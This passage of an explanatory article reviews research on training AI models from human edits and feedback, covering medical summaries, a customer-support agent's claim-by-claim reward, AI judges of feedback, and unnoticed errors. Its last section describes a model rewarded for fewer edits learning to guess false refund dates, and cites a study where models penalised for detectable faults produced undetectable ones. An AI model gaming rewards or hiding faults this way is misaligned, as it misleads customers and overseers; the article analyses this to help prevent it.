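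Jeong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the models on the doctors' original summaries, so the editing itself was not the cause. The problem arises whenever the writer of the training text had information that the model will not have.

They then trained the models again after undoing the ungrounded edits. The new summaries still agreed with the doctors' summaries more than the original models' had, and factual support mostly stayed close to its original level or improved. As they removed more of the ungrounded edits, support rose steadily with little loss of agreement. The filtered training also made the summaries longer. Qwen's grew from 109 words to 220 on average, so each contained about twice as much text that could be wrong.

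A stricter filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one doctor's preferences. Two of the three models then had their best factual scores, but agreement with the doctors' summaries rose less. This may be partly because the filter was bad at recognising preferences. Its labels for these matched the nurse practitioners' on only 13 of 25 edits, compared with 117 of 150 on whether the notes supported an edit. It probably mistook some useful corrections for preferences and removed them.

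Nurse practitioners also compared the models' summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on all edits. The model trained with the first filter did at least as well as the original in nine cases, and the model trained with the stricter filter did so in six. Ten patients are too few to show which filter is better, but the result for unfiltered edits agrees with the automatic scores.

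The experiment can't show how large the harm would be with real edits, because GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the doctor's summary, while a busy doctor might change only a few words. Some facts may also have looked ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks the notes that contained them. Still, this is the clearest evidence that edits can make a model both more useful and less truthful, and that filtering can prevent most of the harm.

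### Checking people's replies claim by claim

A second T-Tech study, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026), found the same mismatch in replies that support workers had written themselves. The researchers wanted to train an AI agent to answer questions about the company's customer referral programme, and they used these whole replies instead of edits to drafts.

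A checking program built on GPT-5.2 compared the workers' statements with the company's documents and the customer records available to the AI agent. It could fully verify 74.8% of 8,680 factual claims, but because a reply may contain several claims, only 54.8% of the 2,760 replies had nothing left unresolved. The unverified claims could still be true, since about half of them concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete, and the workers may have seen the full records.

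The researchers first used these claims to improve the system's information by adding missing rules to the documents and extending the software's access to customer data. When they still could not verify a claim, they changed what the model learned from the replies.

The main part of the new reward is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c).

Here p is the share of the AI agent's claims that are supported by information it looked up in that conversation. The coverage c is the share of the worker's verified claims that the agent's answer includes, adjusted for whether that answer meets the customer's need. Smaller terms encourage the agent to look things up and penalise it for breaking the company's rules or writing too much.

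Suppose a worker once told a customer, "Refunds take up to 30 days. Yours left our bank this morning." The first claim is in the policy, but the second comes from a bank record that the AI agent can't see, so only the first counts towards coverage. Ignoring the adjustments, four possible replies would score as follows:

| The AI agent's reply | p | c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds take up to 30 days. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
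| Refunds take up to 30 days. Yours left our bank this morning. | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| We refund the card you paid with. (True, and in the policy.) | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Refunds take up to 14 days. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model simply learned to imitate the worker, the second reply would count as the perfect answer, even though it would probably be false for the next customer.

In an offline comparison using an earlier version of the reward, the researchers gave credit either for covering all of a worker's claims or for covering only the verified ones. Counting only verified claims reduced the share of the AI agent's written answers that contained a hallucination from 39.1% to 32.5%, but it also reduced the share that met customers' needs from 72.6% to 68.3%.

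Removing the unverified claims from the replies did not make them good examples to imitate, either. A model trained on replies containing only verified claims met the customer's need in 55.2% of cases, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned from GPT-5.5's solutions to the same kind of request.

T-Tech then tried the AI agents on real customers in two randomised trials:

| Trial and system | Closed without a human | Reviewed conversations with a critical error |
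|---|---|---|
| Nine days: imitation of GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Nine days: claim-by-claim reward | 84.4% | 0.9% |
| Eight days: existing scripted bot | 63.3% | Not reported |
| Eight days: claim-by-claim reward | 80.8% | 0.7% |

The main result is the rise from 63.3% to 80.8%, in a trial with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Fewer customers also came back within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%), which suggests the new system helped more people, rather than just leading more of them to close the conversation without getting what they needed. It also cut support workers' time per customer by 30%.

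However, the new system had better documents and tools than the old bot as well as a newly trained model, so that trial doesn't show how much the claim-by-claim reward contributed. The nine-day trial gives better evidence. In 800 conversations with each model, reviewers found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the imitating model's answers and 0.6% of answers from the model trained with the new reward. Even in this trial, though, the imitating model had copied GPT-5.5 rather than people.

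"Verified" also means only that the company's own sources agree. If the policy document still gave the old 14-day refund period, an AI agent that repeated it would get full credit.

### Can software tell which feedback is useful?

Both Airbnb systems rely partly on language models to filter feedback. Such a filter may discard the most valuable feedback if the model doesn't rate it as an improvement.

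In an earlier study of chatbots, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined comments that users make in passing, such as a request to clarify an answer. Training on the content of these comments helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones. They concluded that such feedback was too noisy to be a dependable training signal.

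Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies largely with the AI judges in studies of this kind. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. A model then revised each answer, once with feedback on the error and once without. They ran the same comparison with comments from real conversations.

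| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and even a bare statement that the answer was wrong helped a little. But when an AI judge compared a revision made with feedback to one made without it, the judge often chose the one made without. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose the larger model's fixed answer 54.6% of the time when the errors were planted and 34% of the time when the cases came from real conversations.

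The judge did much better on the smaller model's revisions of planted errors, choosing the right answer 81% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the difference in ability. The judge could spot mistakes that only a weaker model would make, but it tended to miss the same mistakes as the larger model. Improvements in style also seemed to sway it.

The evidence has gaps. The models used the feedback only to revise one answer. The researchers didn't retrain them on it, though they expect training to give the same result. They used another model to judge whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's. They also kept only the feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about half of the total.

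The finding means that a company training on edits should not rely on an AI filter alone to judge factual corrections. Without the refund policy, the filter can't tell that 30 is correct rather than 14, and it may even prefer the version with the warmer closing sentence. The filter needs access to the policy, or a person has to check the edit.

This need not conflict with the Abridge study, whose filter removes edits that bring in new information, because new information can be useful without being good material for fine-tuning. If it applies to every customer, like a refund period, the company can put it in a document that the model can use as a reference. If it concerns one patient's conversation with a nurse, it belongs only in that patient's record.

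### Errors that nobody noticed

Filtering edits doesn't remove errors that people leave in. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the tired support workers left 840 unedited, and 75 of those (9%) were wrong. A developer who used the 840 drafts to reinforce what the model does well, as Mirrokni and colleagues suggest for confirmed responses, would also reinforce the errors.

Edited drafts can also contain errors that the editors missed. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners edited AI-drafted audio descriptions, which tell blind people what is happening in a video. One draft gave the wrong position for a circle drawn on a picture of a neuron, and only two of 15 editors revised it. A developer who treated all the finished descriptions as correct would have 13 training examples that contain the mistake.

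Training on drafts that workers approve unchanged could still improve a model, even if the workers miss some errors. Suppose ten of 100 drafts contain a false refund date and workers correct five of them. The 95 unchanged drafts then include five false dates, so the error rate is about 5%, compared with 10% in all 100. But if nobody notices an error, it will be as common in the training data as in the original drafts, and each round of training will reinforce it.

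Other research suggests how this can do damage. *ContextRL* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models that interpret images on data containing faulty answers that had passed an automatic check. As the share of faulty answers rose from 0% to 30%, performance fell on most tests, especially those of mathematical reasoning. Software had approved these answers, but faulty answers approved by a person could do the same harm, since the model is trained on them in the same way.

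The danger grows when a model's output gradually replaces independent human work. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied medical prediction systems that influence the records developers later use to update them. If a doctor accepts a wrong prediction, it enters the records as fact. After several updates, the model may be predicting its own past outputs instead of patients' conditions. None of the learning techniques the researchers tried could cope with such systematic errors.

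A developer can keep some missed errors out of the training data by using an approved draft only if a second person has checked it, or if the editor who approved it has recently caught most of a set of deliberately inserted errors. A hospital can also have staff write some replies without an AI draft, which gives it examples that the model's mistakes have not affected.

A developer who trains a model to need fewer edits creates a further problem, because an error costs the model nothing if nobody notices it. Suppose the model doesn't know a shop's refund period. It could leave a gap for the support worker to fill in, or it could guess. If the guess is right half the time and workers correct 60% of the wrong ones, 100 replies would turn out like this:

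| What the model does | Edits | False dates sent to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a gap, which workers fill in correctly | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses | 30 | 20 |

A reward for fewer edits favours guessing, and would do so more strongly if tired workers made fewer corrections. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which poor oversight shapes training and so becomes more entrenched.

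In the reinforcement learning experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising only detectable faults led models to produce undetectable ones at a high rate, which supports the general concern.

The shop could change the incentive by having someone check a random sample of sent replies against the policy and penalising each remaining error much more heavily than an edit. If a false date counted as ten edits, the penalty would be 230 for guessing and 100 for leaving a gap. This works only for errors the second checker can recognise, so they need to have the policy in front of them and not rely on whether the reply sounds right.
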